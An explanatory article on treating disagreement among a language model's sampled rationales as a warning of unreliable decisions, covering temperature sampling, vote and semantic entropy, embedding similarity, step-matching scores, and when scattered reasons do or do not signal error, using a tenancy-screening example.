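# Disagreement among a language model's sampled rationales as a warning of unreliable decisions

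## What is the proposal to treat scattered reasons as a warning sign?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Organisations can use one to decide individual cases, such as whether to remove a post, whether to accept an application, or which billing code to use for a hospital visit. When someone runs the same case through the model several times, rationale disagreement is the extent to which its explanations of the decision differ in meaning. Some researchers propose treating scattered explanations as a sign that the decision is unreliable, and passing such cases to a person.

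Suppose a letting agency has a model screen tenancy applications, and it runs one application five times with the same instructions and documents. The model refuses every time but gives a different main reason on each run: an income too low for the rent, a four-month gap in the address history, a missing letter from the employer, a short credit record, and a dog that the lease would not allow. Someone who reads these reasons may wonder whether the application has five faults or none, even though the unanimous refusals make the decision look settled.

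The decision is the *verdict*, and the text that justifies it is the *rationale*. The word rationale carries no promise that the text reflects how the model arrived at the verdict. With those two terms the proposal comes down to three steps:

1. Sample. Run the case through the model several times, with randomness in the generation, and keep each verdict together with its rationale.
2. Measure the scatter. Work out how far the rationales differ in meaning, leaving aside differences that are only a matter of wording.
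3. Route. Let the verdict stand where the rationales agree, and send the case to a person where the scatter passes a threshold.

The proposal leaves open questions such as how many runs to make, what counts as the same reason, and where to set the threshold. Published versions also differ on whether a case like the tenancy refusal should go to a person.

### Why one model gives several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token from them. A setting called temperature controls how even the probabilities are. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the probability of a token with score u as exp(u/T) divided by the sum of exp(u/T) over all the candidates, where T is the temperature.

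Suppose a model writing a refusal has reached the words "the main problem is the applicant's", and the candidates for the next word are "income" with a score of 2, "address" with 1 and "references" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, "income" rises to 87%. At 2, it falls to 51%, so almost half of all runs would continue with something else. The model computes each new set of scores from the text so far, including the tokens it has already drawn, so one early draw can settle the subject of the whole rationale. If the model draws "address", for example, the refusal goes on to discuss addresses.

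As the temperature approaches zero, the model always takes the top-scoring token, so repeated runs should in theory be identical. In practice they are not quite identical, at least when customers use a model through a provider's interface, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines. Several recent models also no longer let users set the temperature. *Options and Reasoning Effort*, part of the documentation for the web-programming framework Nette, reports that the newest Claude models, and OpenAI's from GPT-5.1 on, reject a request that sets a temperature, while Gemini silently ignores the setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, lists the removal of the temperature setting among the changes in Claude Opus 4.7.

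Repeated runs of current models still differ. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models judge Korean customer-support dialogues against written rules, three times per request. Agreement between the repeats ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So an agency that cannot set the temperature still gets some variation but cannot control how much, and a threshold for scatter that suits one model may not suit its replacement.

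A model picks its verdict from a short fixed list but writes its rationale as free text, so two rationales will usually differ in some word even when the verdicts match. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) examined two families of models, with 100 pairings of model and case in each and three runs per pairing. The decision stayed the same across all three runs while the text of the reason changed in 38 pairings in the Llama family and 22 in the GPT-OSS family. These counts compare exact text, so they would include a pair such as "the income does not cover the rent" and "the rent is more than the applicant can afford", which give the same reason in different words. The second step of the proposal has to filter such pairs out.

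Rationales can also differ in substance while the verdict stays the same. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models repeatedly check computer-written HR texts against yes-or-no criteria at temperature 0. Verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. But on one criterion, a word limit, the most common justification appeared in only about 19% of the runs on average, because the models kept reporting different word counts.

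### The two simpler signals

Comparing texts takes work, and there are two cheaper ways to get a warning out of the same model.

*Label disagreement* is how much the sampled verdicts differ. Its simplest measure is the majority share, which is 1 for five refusals out of five and 0.6 for three refusals and two acceptances. Another measure, vote entropy, is 0 when all the verdicts match and rises as the vote nears an even split. It is 0.72 bits for a four-to-one vote and 0.97 bits for a three-to-two vote. The tenancy application has a vote entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, so label disagreement gives no sign that the decision is unreliable.

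The majority share comes from a technique for getting better answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced *self-consistency*, which samples several lines of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer, disregarding the reasoning behind it. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share of samples that agreed with the final answer correlated closely with accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggested that a low share could indicate low confidence.

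When the answers are sentences, counting votes requires deciding which answers are equivalent. *Semantic entropy* groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, put two answers in one group if each logically implies the other. Their worked example asks for the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 (using natural logarithms). If the answers are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" with the same probabilities, the first two form one group with a probability of 0.9, and the entropy drops to 0.33.

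Kuhn and colleagues weighted each meaning by the model's own probabilities, which many providers do not disclose. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a version that only counts the samples with each meaning. In that version, the five tenancy verdicts have an entropy of 0. The same calculation gives the five main reasons an entropy of 1.61, the highest value possible for five samples. The proposal differs from semantic entropy as first defined mainly in which part of the output it groups.

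*Stated confidence* is the level of confidence a model gives, in words or as a number, when asked how sure it is. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, prompted models for a percentage after each step of the reasoning and another for the final answer. This takes only one run, so it needs the least compute of all the signals. Its obvious weakness is that the models in that study mostly reported very high confidence.

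### What makes a warning signal good

A system can use any of these signals for *selective prediction*, deciding automatically only where uncertainty is low and deferring the rest. *Coverage* is the share of cases it decides automatically. Suppose the agency has 1,000 applications, the model would get 100 wrong, and the staff have time to review 200. Coverage is then 80%. If the signal is uninformative, the 200 reviewed cases contain about 20 of the errors, and the error rate among the other 800 stays at 10%. If the signal places 60 of the errors among the 200, only 40 remain in the 800, and the rate falls to 5%. Farquhar and colleagues summarise this kind of gain with a curve that shows the system's accuracy on the remaining questions as it refuses more of the most uncertain ones.

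For this purpose, the signal has to rank cases well. This is separate from *calibration*, which is how accurate its scores are as probabilities. *Cycles of Thought* (Becker and Soatto, 2024) describes a confidence score as well calibrated if, on average, predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct close to 80% of the time. A model that is right about 90% of applications and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are no help in choosing which 200 to review.

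The usual measure of ranking is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct decision, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In an example with five cases, the model's two errors have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and its three correct decisions have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an error with a correct decision. The error at 0.9 scores higher than all three correct decisions, and the error at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

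Five yes-or-no verdicts can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so vote entropy has three possible values, and if almost every case is unanimous, almost every pair is a tie. The AUROC counts a tie as half a pair, so with complete unanimity it is exactly 0.5, however many errors there are. Models as steady in their verdicts as those Shergadwala tested come close to this. Rationales can still differ among the unanimous cases, and much of the proposal's appeal is that they might rank a large group of cases that the votes leave tied.

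### Where the idea comes from

Self-consistency voting dates from 2022 and semantic entropy from 2023. Later in 2023 Tanneru and colleagues made one of the first attempts to measure uncertainty in a model's explanations, by resampling or paraphrasing a question and checking how far the resulting explanations agreed. In 2024 Becker and Soatto built a confidence score that samples several explanations, weights each by the model's estimate of whether it follows from the question, and adds up how strongly the weighted set supports each possible answer. In 2026 researchers began to compare reasoning traces, the text a model writes on the way to its answer, to choose cases for human attention.

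One such proposal, *Disagreement as Data*, comes from educational research. Tajik, Simon and colleagues (2026) had pairs of model agents label passages from mathematics tutoring sessions, then used the similarity of the agents' reasoning traces to find passages where the labelling scheme itself was ambiguous. They treat the traces as text to analyse and warn against taking them as evidence of human-like reasoning.

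Michał Wawer and Jarosław Chudziak, of Warsaw University of Technology, work on content moderation. After a workshop paper, *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans* (2026), they turned the idea into explicit routing rules. Five agents built on one model, each with instructions to stress a different concern such as harm or free expression, decide whether to keep or remove a post. What happens next depends on both the verdicts and the reasons. These are the default rules that Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, set out:

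| | Verdicts agree | Verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons similar | Decide automatically | Send to a person |
| Reasons different | Decide automatically, keep the various explanations | Seek more context |

The tenancy refusal is in the bottom left cell, so these rules would let it through without review. Wawer and Chudziak see it as a sign of robustness when independent routes lead to the same verdict. Wang and colleagues had the same intuition about self-consistency, which they compare to how people trust an answer more when several ways of thinking support it.

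*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behaviour in AI agents, follows the opposite rule. A model judges each record three times, and at least two judgments must agree on a yes-or-no label. If the judgments behind the winning label disagree on the mechanism, the label stands but the record goes on a list for human review. The five refusals would go on that list.

The moderation work differs from the plain form of the proposal in two further ways. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) give each agent different instructions, whereas the agency repeats the same request. The advantage of their rules vanished when all five agents had identical prompts. Wawer and Chudziak also try to predict where human annotators disagree, which helps find contested cases, where competent people give different verdicts. But a model can just as easily be wrong about an application on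 which every competent person would agree.

The proposal's worth therefore depends on whether disagreement among rationales predicts errors, and whether it adds anything to counting verdicts. It could predict errors without adding anything. Reasons for refusing an application naturally differ from reasons for accepting it, so rationales will tend to scatter when the verdicts split, and a measure of scatter could have a respectable AUROC because of the split alone. Finding out what the reasons contribute requires comparing rationales among samples that reached the same verdict, as all five did for the tenancy application.

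## How is disagreement among rationales measured?

A program measures disagreement among rationales by reducing several texts to one number. It can average the similarity of every pair of rationales, group rationales that give the same reason, or match them step by step. Researchers developed most of these methods for short answers, such as the name of a city. Rationales are harder to compare because they are longer and often give several reasons.

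### Average similarity

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate program, the embedding model, produces these lists and is designed to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list defines a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the *cosine similarity* of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their directions. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

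Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, defined the scatter of M responses as one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

scatter = 1 − [2 / (M(M − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Here eᵢ is the embedding of response i, and M(M − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. If the pairwise similarities of three rationales are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, their average is 0.85, so the scatter is 0.15.

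The method was a response to semantic entropy, which groups two answers together only if each implies the other. Grewal and colleagues showed that this test can separate answers that mean the same thing. In one example, one sentence said that mitochondria produce energy "for the cells" and the other that they provide it "to cells in the body". The entailment model (a program that judges whether one sentence implies another) rejected the pair, although its cosine similarity was 0.974. On short-answer questions, average similarity ranked errors at least as well as semantic entropy for all three models and all three datasets. It was also more lenient. At the best cut-off for a Llama model on one dataset, it accepted 78% of the correct answers and 26% of the wrong ones, while semantic entropy accepted 65% and 17%.

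This leniency can be a serious problem for rationales. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that cosine distance can place contradictory claims close together. For example, "the income covers the rent" and "the income does not cover the rent" share a topic and nearly all their words, so an embedding model may put them closer together than two refusals on different grounds.

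Some tools save work by comparing one original response with each of the others, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) does in one of its scores. The result depends on which response is the original. Suppose nine of ten rationales give the same reason. The original matches none of the other nine if it is the odd one out, and eight of them otherwise. Averaging agreement over all 45 pairs gives 0.8 in both cases.

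### Groups of reasons

The second family applies the semantic entropy calculation to reasons instead of answers. A program sorts the n rationales into groups that give the same reason, works out the share pₖ of rationales in each group k, and computes

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The entropy of n rationales is 0 if they all give the same reason and ln n if each gives a different one.

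The formula is simple, but sorting the rationales into groups is difficult. Mutual implication is a poor test here, because a rationale that mentions a low income and an address gap does not follow from one that mentions only the income. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) forms the groups from distances between embeddings instead. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether two responses followed the same line of reasoning. Its procedure compares each new response with one representative of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

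Comparing each rationale only with a group's representative assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This is often false for rationales. Suppose a judge counts two refusals as similar when they share a ground, and of three refusals, one cites the income, one cites the address gap, and one cites both. If the refusal citing both comes first, it becomes the representative and the other two join it, giving one group. If the income-only refusal comes first, the address-only refusal doesn't match it, so there are two groups.

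Analysts also have to choose between counting rationales equally and weighting them by the model's probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues first used probability weighting for short answers, but counting is safer for long texts. If two 200-token rationales differ by an average of 0.05 nats per token in log probability, the more probable one gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much weight as the other. Unless the method corrects for length, a single rationale can get nearly all the weight.

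Counts have a problem of their own, which is that a reason that never comes up in the sample adds nothing to the entropy. Estimates from few samples therefore tend to be too low. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed this for short answers by comparing the usual ten-sample estimate with a reference value from 100 samples. Their correction borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If a sample of n contains k groups, and f₁ of those groups appear only once, the estimated total number of groups is

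kn / (n − f₁)

Ten rationales that split 4/3/1/1/1 contain five distinct reasons (k = 5), three of which appear only once (f₁ = 3), which gives an estimate of about seven reasons, two of them unseen. Five refusals with five different reasons make the denominator zero, so the formula gives no total. McCabe and colleagues switch to another estimator in that case. Their corrected entropy had a lower mean squared error than the usual estimate in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, by roughly 30% to 65%.

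### Matching the steps

Average similarity and grouping treat each rationale as a single block. Tanneru and colleagues instead compared explanations step by step in their 2023 study. Their score, chain-of-thought agreement (CoTA), checks whether each step in one explanation has an equivalent somewhere in the other:

CoTA(a, b) = [Σᵢ maxⱼ E(aᵢ, bⱼ) + Σⱼ maxᵢ E(aᵢ, bⱼ)] / (number of steps in a + number of steps in b)

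E is 1 if an entailment model finds the two steps equivalent, and 0 otherwise. Suppose explanation a has three steps (the rent is £1,200, the income is £2,500, the income is too low) and explanation b has only the last two. Two of a's steps and both of b's have a match, so the score is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. The order of the steps doesn't affect the score. Tanneru and colleagues average the score over comparisons with one original explanation. They call the result uncertainty, but a higher value means more agreement, so readers have to reverse it before comparing it with other measures of disagreement.

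The researchers drew five explanations per question by resampling at a temperature of 1, and ten more by paraphrasing the question. Paraphrasing tests whether the reasoning stays the same when the wording changes in ways that should not matter. An agency could also use it when its model's temperature cannot be set. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of uncertainty measures, describes a method called SAC3 that varies the model as well as the wording.

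Tanneru and colleagues reported that correct answers had more consistent explanations on average, but the evidence is thin. They tested 100 questions from each of three mathematics sets and two common-sense sets. For GPT-3.5, none of the ten differences between correct and wrong answers was statistically significant at the 5% level. For InstructGPT, an older model, four of the ten were significant, all on mathematics. Neither model showed a significant difference on the common-sense sets, which ask for answers such as yes or no and so are the most similar of the five to a verdict on a case.

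The study also related consistency to *faithfulness*, which is how closely an explanation reflects the way the model reached its answer. Tanneru and colleagues measured faithfulness by cutting explanations short and checking whether the model still gave the same answer. If it often does, the explanation probably had little influence on the answer. They found that more consistent explanations tended to be more faithful, though one of the five datasets was an exception. But they measured faithfulness for whole datasets, so the result gives little guidance on a single case.

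#### Comparing reasoning as graphs

A list of steps does not record which step depends on which. Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, represent each explanation as a graph, which they call a reasoning topology. Their method has five stages:

1. The model lists the sub-questions it would need to answer to settle the main question.
2. The model answers each sub-question.
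3. The model links the answers into a graph that runs from the question to the final answer. The nodes are answers and the edges are sub-questions.
4. A program computes the cheapest way to turn one graph into another. Replacing a node or edge costs one minus the cosine similarity of the two texts. Deleting one costs more if it is unlike the rest of its graph, so a redundant step is cheap to remove.
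5. After repeating this for every pair of graphs, the program takes the variance of the distances as the uncertainty score.

The variance is an odd choice for the last stage because it can fall when the reasons differ more. If five refusals give five different reasons, all at distance d from one another, the distances between different graphs do not vary, so their variance is 0, the same as for five identical refusals. Da and colleagues take the variance over the full distance matrix, which also includes the zero distance between each graph and itself. The five different reasons then score 0.16d², while a 3–2 split between two reasons scores 0.25d², so the model would appear more certain when it gives five reasons than when it gives two. The mean distance would not have this problem.

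Da and colleagues tested the score against faithfulness, not accuracy. A good uncertainty score should fall as faithfulness rises, so the correlation should be negative. On a set of school mathematics problems, it ranged from −0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B to +0.12 for Phi-4. On yes-or-no questions it was weaker for most of the models, ranging from −0.29 to +0.01. Phi-4 and the small Llama3-8b were the worst at producing valid graphs, and Da and colleagues recommend the method for models that follow instructions well. The method is also limited as a check on decisions, because the model builds these graphs in response to special prompts, and they may differ from the rationale it would have written alongside its verdict.

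### Separating the reasons from the verdicts

All of these scores can rise just because the verdicts differ. An example with ten samples per application shows how to separate disagreement among the rationales from disagreement among the verdicts.

In Case A, the letting agency's model refuses all ten times. The reason is a low income in four refusals, an address gap in three and a missing letter from the employer in three. The vote entropy is 0, but the reason entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09 nats.

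In Case B, the model refuses six times, always because of the income, and approves four times, always because of the applicant's savings. The vote entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67 nats. The reason entropy is also 0.67 because the reasons split exactly as the verdicts do, so counting the reasons adds no information.

The general relationship follows from the rules of probability. Let V be the verdict in a randomly chosen sample and R its reason. The probability of a particular combination is p(v, r) = p(v) × p(r | v), where p(r | v) is the share of reason r among the samples with verdict v. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the entropy of the combinations splits into two parts:

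H(R, V) = −Σ p(v, r) ln p(v, r)

= −Σ p(v) ln p(v) − Σ p(v) Σ p(r | v) ln p(r | v)

= H(V) + H(R | V)

The first part is the vote entropy, which measures label disagreement. The second is *within-verdict rationale disagreement*, which is the average entropy of the reasons behind each verdict, weighted by how often that verdict occurs.

Case C shows why the split matters. The model again refuses six times and approves four times. Three refusals cite the income and three cite the address gap, while all four approvals cite the savings.

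| | Verdicts | Split of reasons | H(V) | H(R \| V) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 10 refusals | 4/3/3 | 0 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Case B | 6 refusals, 4 approvals | 6 and 4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Case C | 6 refusals, 4 approvals | 3/3 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 1.09 |

Cases A and C have the same total, so a raw scatter score does not distinguish them, even though the model's samples all agree in one case and are divided in the other.

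In these three cases each reason leads to only one verdict, so the entropy of the reasons alone, H(R), equals the total entropy. But a short credit record, for example, might lead to refusal in some samples and to approval with a larger deposit in others. H(R) is then smaller than the total by H(V | R), the uncertainty about the verdict that remains once the reason is known.

Published scores differ in whether they measure disagreement about the answer, the reasoning or both. Tanneru and colleagues compare explanations regardless of the answers they lead to, so their score mixes the two. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, propose CoT (chain-of-thought) Entropy. Despite its name, it samples several lines of reasoning, groups them by the decision they reach and computes the entropy of the decisions, H(V). *A Reference-Free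 Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* uses one score for consensus on the answer and another for how stable the reasoning is among samples that support the most common answer. To compute the second score, it breaks each rationale into claims, aligns the claims in order and adds a penalty for any unmatched claim.

Measuring disagreement within one verdict leaves fewer samples. If only one sample in ten approves an application, that approval adds nothing to H(R | V), whatever reason it gives. The maximum reason entropy also falls, from 2.30 nats for ten refusals to 1.79 (ln 6) for six. A threshold set for unanimous cases is therefore too high for cases with a split vote.

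Embedding scores are harder to separate into disagreement about verdicts and disagreement about reasons. An analyst can restrict the average to pairs with the same verdict, but the rest of the score depends both on how often verdicts differ and on how different the reasons for refusals sound from the reasons for approvals. In the tutoring study by Tajik and colleagues, the average cosine similarity of two agents' reasoning was 0.957 when they chose the same label and 0.904 when they chose different ones, which corresponds to distances of 0.043 and 0.096. Ten unanimous samples with those distances would have an average pairwise distance of 0.043. With a 6–4 vote, 21 of the 45 pairs would share a verdict and 24 would not, so the average would rise by about two-thirds, to 0.071, even though the reasons within each verdict differed no more than before.

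### What else changes the score

A similarity threshold from one system can fail in another. In the tutoring study, a similarity of 0.90 is typical of agents that disagree on the label. But with the different embedding model used by Grewal and colleagues, two sentences that both describe ice melting and then boiling have a similarity of 0.893. A threshold between the tutoring study's two averages, 0.904 and 0.957, would flag this harmless paraphrase. Rescaled scores can also be misread. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* adds 1 to the cosine similarity and divides by 2, so that the score runs from 0 to 1. This turns 0.904 into 0.952, which would look like agreement on the original scale.

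The high similarities are probably due partly to the shared format. The agents in the tutoring study worked through the same list of labels, so their texts would have had much in common even when their conclusions differed. An agency that makes its model fill in a fixed form (income, references, history, decision) could expect the same effect. Differences in format that have nothing to do with the reasons can also lower the similarity score. Tajik and colleagues found pairs in which one agent discussed every label in turn and the other went straight to the relevant ones.

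The length of rationales also affects measured disagreement. One extra detail is enough to break mutual implication, even if it is correct and irrelevant to the verdict. Long rationales may also exceed the embedding model's input limit. Tajik and colleagues used BERT, which accepts up to 512 tokens, and cut off anything beyond that. If rationales restate the case first and give their main reason last, this may remove the reasons and leave only the restatements to compare.

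The choice of embedding model affects how useful the score is, not just its scale. Ye and colleagues had a mathematics model check 1,152 steps of worked solutions for mistakes, with ten samples per step. They computed the scatter of its responses with Grewal and colleagues' formula, using two embedding models, MiniLM and NV-Embed. Neither was better on both of the measures reported here. MiniLM was better for detecting wrong checks, with an AUROC of 0.661 against 0.616 for NV-Embed. NV-Embed scored higher, at 0.330 against 0.304, on a measure of how well the mathematics model finds mistakes once the most uncertain steps are set aside.

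Temperature can change an entropy score even when the case stays the same. When the model in the earlier example chooses between "income", "address" and "references", the entropy of that word is 0.44 nats at a temperature of 0.5, 0.83 at 1 and 1.02 at 2. Comparisons between groups of cases may be less sensitive to temperature. In the tutoring study, the median similarities stayed about the same at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. In a later version of their paper, Tanneru and colleagues found that correct answers still had more consistent explanations at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, on the one dataset they checked. They also tried five entailment models, which gave almost identical scores. These results are reassuring about averages, but a fixed threshold requires the scores themselves to remain stable.

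### Can a model judge what counts as the same reason?

A November 2026 study gives reason for caution about having a strong language model sort the rationales, even though wording and format distort the automatic scores. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) set out to classify why twelve models got mathematics problems wrong. One category covered answers in which the model notices an important detail of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers, first with Beesetty's original instructions and then with the plainer ones given to human reviewers.

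Beesetty compared the two sets of judgments on 106 wrong answers. They matched 58.5% of the time, which sounds moderate until one allows for chance. Cohen's kappa does this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would have produced agreement of about 48%, so kappa was only 0.197. A change in instructions had led the same model to classify the failures in the same answers very differently.

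Models can do the task. With the human instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one of the reviewers at a kappa of 0.636, close to the 0.659 between two reviewers. However, both reviewers had the same definition and example, so they may have agreed partly because they shared a narrow reading of the category. Judging whether an answer was right was far easier, and the original judge and the reviewers agreed on that at 0.932. The study is indirect evidence about sorting rationales, because the judge labelled answers one at a time and did not compare pairs. But it suggests that rewriting the prompt could considerably change a model judge's scatter score.

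Beesetty found a second problem that applies to rationales that give several reasons. Half of the failures fitted more than one category, and the classifier checked the categories in a fixed order and assigned each failure to the first one that matched. Depending on that order, the main category's share of failures ranged from 26% to 76%.

The same could happen to the tenancy refusals. Suppose all ten mention the address gap, and four also mention the income, three the credit record and three the missing letter. A classifier that tests for the address gap first puts all ten in one group, so the reason entropy is 0. If it tests for the address gap last, the groups are 4/3/3 and the entropy is 1.09 nats, the same as in Case A. Asking the model to name one main reason for each verdict would remove some of this ambiguity, but the model might choose arbitrarily among reasons it would otherwise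 have listed together. Allowing a rationale to belong to several groups avoids that choice, but the shares then add up to more than one and the entropy formula no longer applies without modification.

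## Why might scattered reasons indicate an error, and why might they not?

Scattered reasons are a warning if the verdict depends on which reason the model happens to write. They may be harmless if several good reasons support the same verdict, or if the model decides first and then writes a justification. Each account has some evidence behind it, and they lead to different predictions about a case like the tenancy refusal, with one verdict and five reasons.

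### When the verdict depends on the reason

When a model writes its rationale before its decision, the words sampled early can affect both what the rationale discusses and what the model decides. For example, the letting agency's model might tend to refuse an application when its rationale starts with the address gap, but approve the same application when it starts with the applicant's savings.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of influence in job applications. A small model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether to interview candidates for an IT post. The researchers restarted the model after each sentence of its reasoning to measure how much that sentence changed the chance of an interview. On one résumé, a remark that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance by 5.9 percentage points. On another, a remark that the question was only whether to interview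 raised it by 7.5 points, the largest effect they list. So a passing remark can shift a decision, but none of these came close to determining it. The researchers had also picked the eight prompts because the model's decisions on them already varied.

When the verdicts are unanimous, the argument has to rest on reasons that have not come up yet. Five refusals with five different reasons suggest that the model has more reasons to draw on, and one of those might lead to approval. A standard estimate of the chance that the next run gives a new reason is the share of runs whose reason has appeared only once. That is 100% for the five different reasons and 0% for five refusals that all cite income. If the agency starts with no view on what share of reasons lead to refusal, and all five reasons so far have done so, the chance that a new reason also leads to refusal is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 86%.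 The next run would then approve the scattered case with a probability of about 14%, and the other case almost never. This shows how scattered reasons could add information to a unanimous vote, although both estimates are crude with five runs and a different verdict on the next run is not the same as an error.

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats scattered premises as a sign of spurious reasoning, and builds this into a voting rule. It merges equivalent steps from several reasoning traces and gives each step a weight. The weight of a basic fact is the share of traces that state it. The weight of a conclusion is the share of traces that reach it, multiplied by the average weight of the premises in its best-supported justification. Suppose all five traces end in refusal. If they all cite only the income, the refusal has a weight of 1 × 1 = 1. If each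 cites a different fault, the weight is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2.

Parulekar and colleagues used these weights to choose between answers to a single question, not to rank cases for review. Across seven benchmarks, their method was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for majority voting. The benefit was clearer on tied votes, where the method was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a random choice among the tied answers.

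### Explanations as classifiers

Becker and Soatto give the relation between reasons and verdicts a precise form. The probability that a model writes explanation e for question q and then gives answer a is p(e|q) × p(a|e,q). Adding this up over all possible explanations gives the probability of the answer:

p(a|q) = Σₑ p(a|e,q) p(e|q)

Each explanation can be treated as a classifier. When an explanation is added to the model's input, the model assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and a different explanation may change those probabilities. The formula averages over these classifiers, much as Bayesian statistics averages predictions over all plausible settings of a model.

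Nobody can list every explanation, so the method works with a sample:

1. The model writes several explanations (five in the main experiments).
2. For each one, the model judges whether the explanation follows from the question. The probability it gives to "true" is the explanation's plausibility, ρ.
3. The model reads the question together with the explanation and assigns a probability to each answer.
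4. A program averages these probabilities, weighting each explanation by its ρ divided by the sum of all the ρ values.

The second step is there because a fluent explanation may not explain anything. Becker and Soatto's example is "the answer is always (a)", which might produce a confident and correct answer to one question but would be useless on others. They also found that the model's probability for an explanation barely distinguished explanations of correct answers from those of wrong ones. The plausibility score did identify some of the bad explanations.

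With invented numbers, the five tenancy refusals might look like this:

| Reason | Plausibility ρ | Weight | p(refuse) given this reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income too low | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Address gap | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Missing letter | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Short credit record | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

The weighted average is 0.90. It would have been 0.95 if all five explanations had cited the income. It is lower because the other reasons support refusal slightly less strongly, not because they differ from one another. If every explanation gave refusal the same probability c, the average would be c however many explanations there were, because the weights add up to 1.

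For a second application, the model gives only two reasons. One is a low income, with a plausibility of 0.9 and a 0.95 probability of refusal. The other is large savings, with a plausibility of 0.8 and a 0.10 probability of refusal. Confidence in refusal is (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10) / 1.7, or 0.55. Because the two reasons favor opposite decisions, refusal is far less certain than it would be with five reasons that all favored it.

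So the argument that scattered reasons make a verdict fragile holds only if the probability of the verdict changes from one reason to the next. The weighted standard deviation of that probability is 0.05 for the first application and 0.42 for the second, but a measure of how much the reasons differ in meaning could easily rank the two applications in the opposite order.

The formula can still give low confidence when the vote is unanimous. If each of five reasons gave refusal a probability of only 0.6, all five runs would end in refusal about 8% of the time, and confidence would still be 0.6. Confidence is low here because each reason only weakly supports refusal, and it would be the same if all five reasons were identical. An agency whose provider does not disclose these probabilities could estimate them by fixing one reason at a time and asking for the verdict several times.

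Becker and Soatto's score ranked errors better than vote counting on average in their tests, but this does not show that uniform reasons are a good sign, because the formula they tested does not favor them. One passage in their appendix does suggest that uniformity is good, since it describes an answer as stable when it has a single plausible explanation that leads back to it.

### When several reasons are each enough

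A sound decision can have more than one sufficient reason. If the agency's rules require an adequate income and a complete address history, an applicant who has neither can be refused on either ground. A model that cites the income on one run and the address gap on the next has made no mistake, and the refusal would still be justified if one of the reasons turned out to be wrong.

Self-consistency depends on different lines of reasoning being able to reach the same correct answer. Wang and colleagues expected that problems needing more deliberate thought would have a greater variety of routes to the right answer. They also hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones. Xiao and Zhu write in their textbook that incorrect paths are likely to be diverse and to end in random errors.

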